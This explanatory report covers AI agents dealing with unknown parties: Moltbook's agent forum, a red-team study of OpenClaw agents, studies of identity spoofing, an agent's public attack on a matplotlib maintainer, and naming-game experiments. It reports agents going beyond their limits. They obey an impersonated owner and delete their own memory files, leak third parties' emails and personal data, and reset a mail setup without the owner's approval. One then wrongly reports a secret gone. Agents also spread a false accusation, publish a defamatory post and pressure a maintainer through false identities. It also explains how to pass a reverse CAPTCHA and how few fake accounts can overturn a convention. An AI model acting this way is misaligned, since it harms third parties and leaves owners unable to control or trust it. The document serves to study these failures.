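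Li may still be right about the viral posts, but their timing is weak evidence. Only 15.3% of accounts were classified as autonomous, so four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. Tracing individual posts gives better evidence. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, looked into several widely shared screenshots and found that they either came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. He told Fortune that the site probably held a mixture of human writing, AI writing and something in between.

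Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that builds agent systems, as saying that people are involved at every stage, from setup to publishing. That is overstated if he means a person approves each post, because an agent on a timer can publish while its operator sleeps. But the operator has usually written the agent's persona, so a post that comes from a program can still say what a person wanted it to say. Moltbook's instructions also suggested topics, such as something the agent had recently helped its "human" with.

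### Four accounts and a third of the comments

Timing is more useful for finding accounts that belong together. Li found that four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those collected up to 5 February. On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Almost all of their activity with a readable date was on 5 February, and their share of comments then fell to 0.5%.

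Independent agents would be unlikely to arrive so close together so often, which makes a shared script the best explanation. It is less certain that one person ran it, as Li argues, because Li also found that the four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts. That could mean several operators or one operator with many prompts. The accounts' true share may also have been much smaller than 32.4%, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found a peak of 2.2 million comments in one day between 4 and 6 February, far more than the 405,707 comments Li had collected by then.

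The four accounts published more than 118,000 comments on 5 February, although Moltbook's instructions limited each account to 100 a day. The server evidently did not enforce that limit, and a person running a script had no reason to follow an instruction file written for agents.

### Posts with few replies

Moltbook's agents rarely held conversations. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March. About 60% of posts received no comments. Among those that did, 85.6% had no replies to any comment, and 91.4% of the authors never commented under their own post. The first comment typically came within a minute, but software classified 64.6% of the comments as having no argumentative connection with the post.

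Both studies measured reciprocity. When one agent commented on another's post, they counted the link as reciprocal if the second agent ever commented on a post by the first. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 3.3% of links were reciprocal, compared with 22% for followers on Twitter and 30–60% in other online communities. Li, with less data, found 1.09%. These figures may be somewhat low because both collections missed some comments, but the missing comments are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Zhang, Mei and colleagues, in *Agents in the Wild*, studied 27,269 agents over nine days and likewise wrote of an "illusion of sociality".

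Agents in controlled experiments can settle on shared conventions, so the lack of conversation on Moltbook may be due more to the site's design than to the agents' abilities. Each time an agent checked Moltbook, it downloaded a list of steps from the site and worked through it. Until about 1 March, the list did not tell agents to look for replies to their own posts. A new version then made replies the first priority and told agents not to post just because time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48%, although authors were no more likely to return to their threads in the four days of data that followed. The site's operator could thus change what thousands of agents did by editing one file, so Moltbook itself was partly behind what they posted.

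A reputation system needs participants who meet again and remember how they were treated. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of the agents that had acted at least five times had stopped before the last two days of the study. Karma meant little for those that stayed, because it was almost unrelated to how active an account was. The account with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had published four posts. Agents hardly ever downvoted anything, so a poor record had few consequences. The ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

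### A puzzle that people are supposed to fail

In February 2026 Moltbook introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for a language model but take a person too long to solve. An ordinary CAPTCHA, such as reading distorted letters, is easy for people and hard for programs. When an account submitted a post, it had to solve a lobster-themed maths problem, written in garbled text, within a time limit.

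Browser Use, which makes software for web-browsing agents, describes its similar test for sign-ups. The software randomly picks a problem type, numbers and a language, and spells out the numbers in that language. It then mixes capital and small letters, inserts symbols and breaks up the spacing. In one problem, a bird flies back and forth between two approaching trains. If the trains are 120 km apart and each travels at 30 km/h, they meet after two hours, so a bird flying at 50 km/h covers 100 km. Most people could solve a clean copy, but they would need time to decipher the garbled one, especially if a number appeared as "luka", the word for five in the constructed language Toki Pona.

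A person can pass the test by using a language model only for the puzzle. She writes a post and gives it to a script, which submits it to Moltbook and receives the puzzle. The script sends the puzzle to a language model and returns the model's answer before the time runs out. The answer is evidence that somebody had access to a language model, but the model did not write the post. Harder puzzles would not help, because a person can have an agent solve any puzzle that an agent can solve. A security review on ClawHub, a site that distributes add-ons for OpenClaw, similarly advises users of an add-on that generates these tests not to treat a pass as proof of identity.

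The puzzle does even less to limit how many accounts one party can run, since a script can solve one for each account. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the weeks before and after 25 February, when the requirement appeared in Moltbook's instructions. Posts rose from about 12,000 to 32,000 a day, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzle probably did not cause the increase. Some form of check seems to have existed earlier, as 60.3% of posts from the week before were marked as verified. In the week after, only 27.6% were, and most of the rest were pending.

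Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and brought its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 6 June, Moltbook reported 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839, or about 7%, were "human-verified". The label means that a person had claimed the agent, not that anyone had checked whether the agent was a program or whether the same person had claimed many others through different X accounts.

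## Agents, owners and strangers on a shared chat server

People reading Moltbook could not tell who was behind an agent. An agent on a chat server likewise cannot tell who is writing to it, and its mistakes can do more damage because it acts on what people ask. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in early 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory files and unrestricted shell access, which let them run any command on their own machines.

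### Owners, non-owners and providers

The agents worked on two Discord servers. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn shared the first and ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira shared the second and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a separate virtual machine, so none could reach files on anyone's personal computer.

An agent's owner was the person who had set it up and controlled it. Chris owned Ash, and Andy owned Doug and Mira. Everyone else who talked to an agent, including most of the researchers, was a non-owner. The model's provider, Moonshot or Anthropic, took no part in the chats but could affect them. When a researcher asked Quinn about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, its answer broke off with an "unknown error", which Shapira and colleagues attributed to Moonshot's service.

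People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely did anything important unprompted. Each agent's instructions identified its owner, but the agent had to work out whether a message came from that person.

### One false name in two channels

A Discord account has a display name that its holder can change at any time and a numeric user ID that stays the same. One researcher, who did not own Ash, repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed the display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused again.

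The researcher then opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name, and this time Ash accepted the researcher as its owner. It followed instructions to delete the files holding its memory, persona, tool settings and records of people. The researcher also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access. The paper is inconsistent about whether Ash also shut down its system. The case summary says it complied, but a caption says only that it began preparing to.

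Ash had caught the false name by comparing messages. Suppose the researcher's account number was 41 and Chris's was 7. In the first channel, Ash could see that the researcher had used account 41 to ask for other people's information under one name, then changed the name to Chris. In the private channel, account 41 had the name Chris from the start. Neither the earlier requests nor Ash's suspicions carried over, and Ash had no record that Chris's account number was 7, so it relied on the display name and the tone of the messages.

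The false name probably mattered a great deal. In another session, a researcher who did not pose as the owner demanded that Ash delete its entire memory file to make amends for publishing people's names. Ash made several concessions, even agreeing to leave the server, but refused to delete the file. It had deleted that file and others when it believed the request came from Chris. The two sessions differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

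### What a fixed account number leaves open

As a partial remedy, Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's account number into the agent's standing instructions, which OpenClaw supplies in every channel. Ash would then have seen that account 41 was not its owner's account, number 7, even in a conversation with no history.

A Discord number is only useful on Discord. The agents also answered email, and an agent that works across several services needs a reliable identifier on each, which some services may not offer. *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a warning that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, does not guarantee unique agent names. The warning includes a proposal to add a persistent identifier.

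The software around an agent can also use the wrong detail to identify a user. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) includes security advisories from February 2026 about OpenClaw's lists of permitted users on Telegram, Google Chat and Nextcloud Talk. On all three platforms, the lists relied on names that users could change.

Even a correct account number identifies an account rather than the person using it. In one test, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be Andy and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe this, but they then messaged Andy's Discord account for confirmation and treated the reply as proof of his identity. A thief who controlled the account would have sent the same reply. The agents also reassured each other, but their agreement added little because both relied on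 the same account. They rejected every other form of proof the researcher offered, so if Andy really had lost his accounts, he would have had no way to convince them.

An agent can also misinterpret a correct user ID. Flux saw its own ID on its earlier Discord messages and concluded that a second copy of itself had written them. It began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy, and took about six minutes to resolve the confusion.

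The instructions that contain the owner's number also need protection, because OpenClaw agents can edit them. In another case, Ash added a link in its memory file to rules that a non-owner could still change. After the non-owner changed them, Ash removed people from the server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also shared the rules with Jarvis without being asked. Shapira and colleagues argue that agents will remain vulnerable to impersonation if they rely on the identity a person presents rather than on cryptographic proof or several independent checks.

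### What the agents did for non-owners

People could often get agents to act for them without impersonating an owner. Doug and Mira listed, created and transferred files for non-owners, including people from outside the lab whom Andy had never mentioned. Ash gave one researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and then the full text of nine unrelated ones. Doug revealed Andy's private email address even while declining to arrange a meeting with him.

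To test privacy, the team gave Jarvis a fictional owner named Danny Varga and put invented personal details in his mailbox. Jarvis refused when a researcher asked directly for the Social Security number in an email, but when asked for whole emails, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details. Jarvis seems to have judged the request by its wording rather than by what the answer would contain.

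Jarvis was more careful about changing information. The researcher claimed that the bank account number in one email was wrong and urged Jarvis to correct the stored message. Jarvis could reach the mail server's files but repeatedly refused to alter them.

Ash did ask for confirmation before one drastic action, but from the wrong person. A researcher had given Ash a made-up password to keep secret and then wanted Ash to delete the email that mentioned the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup. The researcher approved this twice, and Ash went ahead without consulting Chris, who then had to reinstall the setup. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the email in the online mailbox.

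Shapira and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom an agent serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes each of them. The agents tended to satisfy whoever messaged them most urgently, recently or coercively. The underlying problem is that a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's messages as text in the same prompt. The prompt can identify the owner, but the model cannot independently verify that a later message comes from that person.

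### A false accusation and a useful warning

After the two weeks ended, a researcher named Natalie posed as Chris again. She told Ash that a named person was trying to harm Chris and all Jews, and asked it to spread the news as widely as possible. Ash emailed everyone on its mailing list and some other people. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but its account was suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several participants were asking Natalie about the message.

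Checking the sender would not have helped the people who received Ash's email, because it really did come from Ash. The impersonation had happened earlier, in a conversation they could not see. During the study, another agent had also put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials after Ash wrote on Moltbook about the password episode, although Natalie had given it the password.

Agents also passed on justified warnings. Natalie separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. Andy later reminded both agents to check their email, and each posted a summary of its recent activity in a shared channel. Although no one had told the agents to share information with each other, Doug read Mira's summary and warned it that Natalie had made the same series of requests to both of them, which looked like an attempt to find out how their systems were arranged. Mira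 asked Andy for guidance and said it would stop complying with such requests.

Doug had better evidence for its warning than Ash had for its accusation. Doug had received the requests itself, and Mira could check Doug's description against its own messages, whereas Ash had only the word of someone it had not verified. But agents that act on one another's warnings can also spread false ones. This exchange prompted the team to test the accusation.

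### Requests the agents refused

Several other attacks failed. One agent refused to publish a fraudulent announcement intended to make other agents send out their identifiers and spread disinformation. It recognised the same instructions when the researcher put them in an image. It also rejected more than 14 variations on messages disguised as system commands, saying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". In another test, an agent refused to forge the sender of an email, even after the researcher explained it was a harmless exercise.

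The agents seem to have been better at recognising harmful requests than at recognising that an ordinary request came from the wrong person. A request to forge an email is suspicious whoever makes it. But Chris could reasonably ask Ash to list its emails or delete its files, so Ash could not judge those requests by their content alone.

### How often agents mistake a claim for proof

*Agents of Chaos* was an exploratory study meant to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded. The team did not document every unsuccessful attempt, so the success rate can't be calculated.

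The study also lacked controls. The paper does not report what Ash would have done if someone had made the same requests in a new private channel under an unfamiliar name. Since Ash did a lot for non-owners, it might have complied with some of those requests anyway. The agents had no restrictions on their tools, and the team upgraded OpenClaw partway through because the earlier version had bugs. The results also cannot show whether Claude or Kimi was safer, because the researchers tested different agents in different ways.

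Later studies in 2026 tested related mistakes under more controlled conditions. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five models that the user had helped develop them, and none accepted the claim on its own. They then asked each model to test the user with its own questions. Claude refused, and ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that the answers could show only what the user knew. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 wrote a test, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer, even though nothing outside the conversation supported the claim.

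Accepting the claim did not necessarily give the user more power. When Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether a verified developer had extra permissions, both answered no. Asking is a weaker test than trying to use those permissions, but the answers show that a model can be wrong about who someone is without granting that person extra permissions in its answer. They report one outcome per model and no failure rates.

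A familiar name can influence agents even when the sender doesn't explicitly claim authority. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested whether malicious emails could make agents leak data. The agents leaked data less often when the emails used job titles instead of colleagues' names, which suggests they had been treating a known name as evidence of who sent an email.

Agents can make the same mistake about other agents. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) analysed 27,826 runs in which a lead agent delegated work and one of the four available helpers had a harmful goal. When the researchers swapped the labels showing which helpers belonged to the lead agent's own model family, without changing the models themselves, the lead agent obtained the harmful helper's response nearly three times as often. When another helper contradicted that response, the lead agent still acted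 on the harmful one in 72% of cases on average.

Hiding the labels was the most consistent of the three defences Mao and colleagues tested. It may work when an agent is choosing between helpers, since the agent can judge their answers without knowing which model wrote them. It would not have worked for Ash, which needed to know whether it was talking to Chris.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how well agents separate people with different permissions. In one test, a model guards confidential information, such as a salary database, that only some users may see, and some of the others falsely claim to have permission. The model is scored out of 100 on privacy, which is how well it withholds information from unauthorised users, and on usefulness, which is how well it serves authorised ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy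 but only 60.4 for usefulness, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1. An agent can therefore avoid being fooled by refusing many people who do have permission.

These scores do not give a rate for cases like Ash's because they combine false claims of permission with other kinds of pressure and with ordinary requests. The model also always sees each user's true role, so it never has to spot a copied name. Even with that help, some models became less reliable as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth.

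## Open-source projects and contributors with unknown operators

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open-source software. A project's maintainers, the people who look after it, are often volunteers, and they regularly accept fixes from people they have never met. On GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code, a stranger can copy a project, edit the copy and open a pull request to ask the maintainers to add the change to the original. The original doesn't change until a maintainer agrees. Maintainers can therefore judge a fix without knowing who wrote it, as long as somebody has time to read it carefully.

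*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports on a talk by Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl. Stenberg said that curl has grown to about 180,000 lines of code and that its list of thanks names more than 3,500 people. He also said that the median project has only one maintainer.

### When writing took longer than reviewing

Accepting contributions from strangers worked partly because contributing was hard. In *Vouch*, the developer mitchellh (2026) argues that the effort of understanding a project's code and writing a change used to deter most people who lacked the skill. That was enough to protect mitchellh's own projects for more than 20 years.

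An example with invented numbers illustrates what happens when contributing takes much less effort. Suppose a stranger would give up to 20 hours of her time to have a change accepted, and writing one takes her 8 hours. Sending it is worthwhile only if it has at least a 40% chance of being accepted. If other contributors reason the same way and each review takes an hour, maintainers spend at most 2.5 hours reviewing for every change they accept. An agent then cuts her work to five minutes per change. A 1 in 240 chance is now enough, so maintainers could spend up to 240 hours reviewing for every change they accept. She can also send 96 changes in the time that one used to take.

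Stenberg's estimates for curl are less extreme. He said that about one in six security reports used to describe a real flaw, compared with one in 20 or 30 by early 2026. At an hour per report, the time spent to find one real flaw would have risen from 6 hours to between 20 and 30. These are one maintainer's estimates, and they don't separate reports by agents from those by people who pasted in a chatbot's answer. Some false reports also take much longer to dismiss. In May 2025 curl received one that included fake output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The report described a function that did not exist, but Stenberg said he spent far too much time on it.

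### A rejected change and a public attack

Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which presented itself as an AI agent named MJ Rathbun, opened a pull request for a small speed improvement. The maintainers had labelled the task a "good first issue", which set it aside for beginners. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, had found the improvement himself and spent longer writing it up than the change would have taken him.

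Willison (2026) describes the pull request as clearly AI-generated and notes that the account's profile had a crustacean emoji, a common sign of OpenClaw agents. Shambaugh closed it because matplotlib required a person who could show they understood any new code.

The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the agent had looked through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information. The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but left the post online and kept sending code to other projects.

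About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The maintainers decided that the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The regular timing does suggest that a program was running, but, as with the Moltbook accounts, a person could still have told it what to write.

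### What the operator claimed

Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, and to prove they controlled the agent by posting an agreed key on one of its accounts. Nobody did so at first. About six days after the attack, an unnamed person published a statement on the agent's blog claiming to be the operator.

According to the statement, which Shambaugh quotes at length, the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator said they told it to find and fix bugs, blog often and manage its own schedule. When it reported comments on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they responded to the criticism only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

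Outsiders can confirm little of this. The pull request, the blog posts and the activity record are public, and whoever wrote the statement could evidently publish on the agent's blog. The rest, including the instruction file the operator shared, depends on the operator's word. According to the file, the agent was a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions, not stand down when it was right, and not be an asshole. The agent had separately posted nearly the same file, without the last few lines, but this is weak corroboration because the operator controlled the agent's accounts.

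Even if the file is genuine, it is unclear who wrote each part of it. OpenClaw agents can edit their own instructions, and the operator said they did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them, while others read as if a model wrote them.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person pretended to be an agent. He pointed out that the research and writing were too fast for a person and that the style differed from the operator's. Both facts suggest that a language model wrote the post, but someone could still have asked for it, since a one-line request would have left the same public traces. The apology and the absence of further attacks are somewhat better evidence against a deliberate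 provocation, but the operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack without explaining why. An undirected attack still seems more likely, though 75% may be too confident without seeing the operator's private messages to the agent.

### Who could have answered for the attack

When the agent submitted its code, matplotlib could close the pull request or ban the account. The attack would normally have led to a ban, but Shambaugh held off to see what happened next. A ban would have had little effect on an operator willing to open another account, and it could not have removed a post from the agent's blog. GitHub could have deleted the account, but Shambaugh asked it not to because he wanted to preserve the public record.

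The company behind the language model could have refused to write the attack or cut the operator off, but the operator claimed to have switched between several companies' models so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing. OpenClaw's developers could not shut the agent down because the program runs on its users' own machines.

That left the operator, whom Shambaugh considered responsible in theory but impossible to find in practice. "Impossible" may be too strong, since a court might have ordered GitHub to disclose what it knew about the account. But that would have been slow and expensive for a volunteer, and would have failed if the operator had signed up with false details. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reports of harm from AI, lists the agent's deployer as unknown.

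Finding the operator would not have settled who was liable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) describes a workshop discussion of how laws on compensation for harm depend on ideas such as foreseeability. An operator who never asked for an attack could argue that they had not foreseen one. The participants saw value in assigning responsibility beforehand, for instance through strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Under such a rule, whether the operator had ordered the post would hardly matter, but Shambaugh would still have had to identify the operator.

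In the same week, the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It then withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotations, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers knew which publication and which journalist to blame. The agent's operator was anonymous, so Shambaugh could only ask them to shut it down. The account soon went quiet, but nobody could have forced the operator to comply.

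An operator can also use several accounts to pressure a maintainer. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent under test had used false identities to pressure a real maintainer, who refused its code.

### Bans, disclosure and a responsible person

Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* bars agents from opening issues or pull requests and from commenting. It has no equivalent of Wikipedia's process for bot operators to apply for approval. People may use AI to understand the code, get ideas or translate their comments, but not to solve problems they could not solve themselves. Maintainers close AI-generated pull requests for beginners' tasks.

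The ban depends on whether a contributor is a person or a program, but it doesn't help anyone find out. It was easy to apply to MJ Rathbun because the account said it was an agent. For less open accounts, maintainers have to rely on writing style. Stenberg's signs of an AI-written report include excessive politeness, perfect English and too many lists, which could also appear in a report from a careful newcomer who used a translation tool. Matplotlib asks people who translate with AI to stay close to their original wording. This may help, but maintainers can still reject a good change because they wrongly guess that an honest contributor is an agent.

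Some projects ask contributors to disclose their use of AI. Matplotlib's pull request form has a section on whether and how the contributor used it. Filling this in takes an honest newcomer a minute, although admitting to AI use may make reviewers more suspicious. Curl required a similar declaration with security reports, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said it worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. He also tried banning reporters who used AI, but this gave them a good reason to lie, and a banned reporter could return the next day under a new name.

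Matplotlib also makes contributors responsible for whatever they submit, with or without AI. A person therefore has to be able to explain each change, which partly answers the question of who is behind it. The rule doesn't require a legal name, so the strongest penalty is usually to ban the account and report it to GitHub. Reviewers can ask questions to test whether a contributor understands the code, but this takes more of their time, and the contributor can paste back a chatbot's answers. Stenberg described maintainers ending up talking to "a proxy for a bot". The rule also disadvantages newcomers, some of whom could have learned from a change they weren't yet able to write alone.

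According to the guide, first-time contributors should wait until the maintainers have accepted or closed one pull request before opening another. This limits how much reviewing one newcomer can demand, but it also makes productive newcomers wait. It doesn't show how many accounts belong to one party, so an operator with 50 accounts could still open 50 pull requests at once.

### Ending payment for bug reports

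Until the end of January 2026, curl ran a bug bounty that paid between $500 and $10,000 for reports of real security flaws. Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty program* that false reports took a serious mental toll and that many reporters seemed to be acting in bad faith. Neowin's *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty over AI slop* quotes a notice in which curl also declines to help researchers get rewards from anyone else.

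Ending the bounty doesn't help answer any of the five questions. It only makes false reports less attractive, and it deprives an honest newcomer who finds a serious flaw of up to $10,000. The early results were also discouraging, and Stenberg wrote on 4 February that closing the scheme "may not make much difference". A developer at his talk said that reports to another project had risen by 600%, though it had never offered a bounty. Money is evidently not the only motive, and some reporters sincerely believe what the chatbot tells them.

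A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each report and paying $20 for a valid one. A reporter who is right one time in 25 would lose an average of $9.20 per report, while one who is right four times in five would gain $6. The fee would partly replace the effort that writing a report used to take, and it resembles the entry costs that economists have studied for newcomers who can change their names. It would also deter people who cannot easily pay online or are unsure whether they have found a real flaw.

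### Lists of people whom someone trusts

The Vouch software requires newcomers to get a recommendation before they contribute to a project. The project keeps a text file of account names, each marked as vouched for or denounced, and anyone not in the file is unknown. When somebody opens a pull request, the software looks up their account and can close the request automatically if nobody has vouched for the account. The terminal program Ghostty uses Vouch, which mitchellh describes as experimental.

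If a project using Vouch blocks only denounced accounts, a denounced person can whitewash their record by returning under a new name. If the project also requires a recommendation, the new name is no use until somebody vouches for it. This requirement also makes it harder for one party to run many accounts, unless a careless or dishonest member vouches for them all.

A recommendation is evidence that somebody trusted an account, but it doesn't show whether a person or an agent is using that account now. Requiring one also burdens honest strangers more than the other policies do, because the software can reject a correct fix before anyone reads it. They first have to become known some other way, such as by joining a discussion.

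Projects can reduce this burden by reading one another's lists, so that a contributor trusted by one project can start work at another, but a mistaken denunciation can spread the same way. In *Show HN*, rosslazer describes an index that collects public Vouch files and scores each user, giving more weight to recommendations from projects with many stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The developer plans to let projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically. Anyone with many accounts could then try to star their own projects and vouch for themselves.

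## Experiments on cooperation among agents that are strangers

A software project that uses Vouch can turn away people whom nobody has recommended. Most forums and marketplaces let strangers in, often with no record of one another's past behavior. In the early 1990s, two economists asked whether strangers playing a game could still cooperate under those conditions. More recently, researchers have run similar games with groups of AI agents, which lets them control the information each agent has about its partner.

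### How distrust can protect strangers

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Michihiro Kandori, 1992) and *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Glenn Ellison, 1994) model a group whose members are paired at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Members cannot recognise one another and see only what happens in their own pairs. The payoffs might be 2 points each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Defecting then earns a player one more point in that round than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

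Cooperation can last if every member cooperates until a partner defects and then defects against everyone. Suppose Ana cheats Ben. He cannot find her again, so he defects against his next partner, who then does the same to someone else. The number of distrustful members can double each round, so in a group of 16 distrust can reach everyone in four rounds. From then on every member gets 1 point a round instead of 2, including Ana, whom the group has punished without knowing who she is.

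Whether this deters Ana depends on how long she expects to keep playing. Suppose, as a rough model, that she gains a point in each of the first four rounds and loses a point in every later one, and that the game continues after each round with probability d. She gains nothing overall by cheating if d⁴ is at least one half, so d must be at least 0.84. In a group of about a million, distrust takes at least 20 rounds to reach everyone, so d must be at least 0.97.

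Mistakes are a more serious problem. If each of 1,000 members defects by accident once in 10,000 moves, somebody will do so about every ten rounds, and under this rule a single accident eventually ends all cooperation. Ellison showed that a group can recover if all its members see the same random public signal and use it to decide when to start trusting again. Cooperation then survives a low rate of mistakes. Ben also needs a reason to punish an innocent partner, since he could slow the spread of distrust by continuing to cooperate. Kandori's proof relied on payoffs that impose a large loss on anyone who cooperates with a defector, but Ellison found that sufficiently patient players can manage without that condition.

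This kind of enforcement does not require anyone to be identified, but it only deters people who expect to stay. If Ana can cheat Ben and leave, only the people who remain face the distrust. An open forum also keeps admitting newcomers who have not been cheated yet, and Ana could return as one of them.

### Agreeing on a name

The naming game tests a simpler kind of cooperation, in which nobody gains by cheating. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) usually put 24 AI agents in a group, all running on the same language model. The software repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its own last five games but nothing about other agents' games.

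The agents didn't know they were meeting strangers. The sample prompt describes a 100-round game against a single partner called Player 2, so an agent that had met five others saw what looked like its history with one partner and had no reason to seek agreement across the group.

Groups nevertheless settled on one letter. Three of the four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so by about round 15, and Llama 2 took longer. In the team's later work, a round is one pairing for every agent in the group, so 15 rounds would be about 360 pairings. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

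Groups sometimes favoured a letter that individual agents did not prefer. In one test, Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, and with no memory they chose each about half the time. They nearly always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. By the third game, the model treated the letters differently. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 84.8% of the time. With the letters reversed, an agent in the same position chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Repeated pairings amplified such differences, and with a related model, Llama 3, all 40 groups settled on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

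In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how models respond to each possible memory and used those probabilities to simulate much larger groups. As groups grew, the outcome became more predictable, until every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The group size needed for this ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents settled on "his", even though individual agents of all four models had started with nearly the same preferences. Testing one agent would therefore not reveal what a forum full of its copies would do.

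### How few agents can change a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other name, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of the group for Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67% for Llama 2, partly because a name that the model favoured was harder to displace. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name without any such agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

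On an open forum, one party could supply the whole minority by creating fake accounts, which is known as a Sybil attack. If the threshold were 25%, 25 fake accounts would be enough to change the convention on a forum with 75 honest members. The accounts would only have to keep using the same word, which requires no rule-breaking or lying.

It is less clear how far these groups negotiate. Critics argued that the models might be reproducing naming experiments from their training data. Flint Ashery and colleagues had also tested random strings as names, for which the models are unlikely to have memorised an answer, and groups still reached agreement. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the researchers wrote that they had not meant to test whether conventions emerge under arbitrary conditions.

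*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) repeated the game with twelve open-weight models, ten of which usually formed a convention. At first, every agent saw the ten names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, seven of the eight models tested still agreed every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The agents had therefore agreed faster at first partly because copies of one model read the same list in the same way. List order cannot explain the earlier results, because Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the names for every agent in every game. But copies may still prefer the same names, and a mixed population would have less of this advantage.

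Bin Tareaf's tipping points also varied. Of the nine models given this test, two changed when committed agents made up 20% of the group, two at 30% and three at 40%. The other two did not change even at 40%, the highest share tested. These differences make it hard to set a safe limit for a forum whose operators don't know which models its visitors use.

Conventions can also arise outside such games. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in July 2026 chose their own names and developed norms for claiming and halting work, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

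### Giving to a partner who cannot repay

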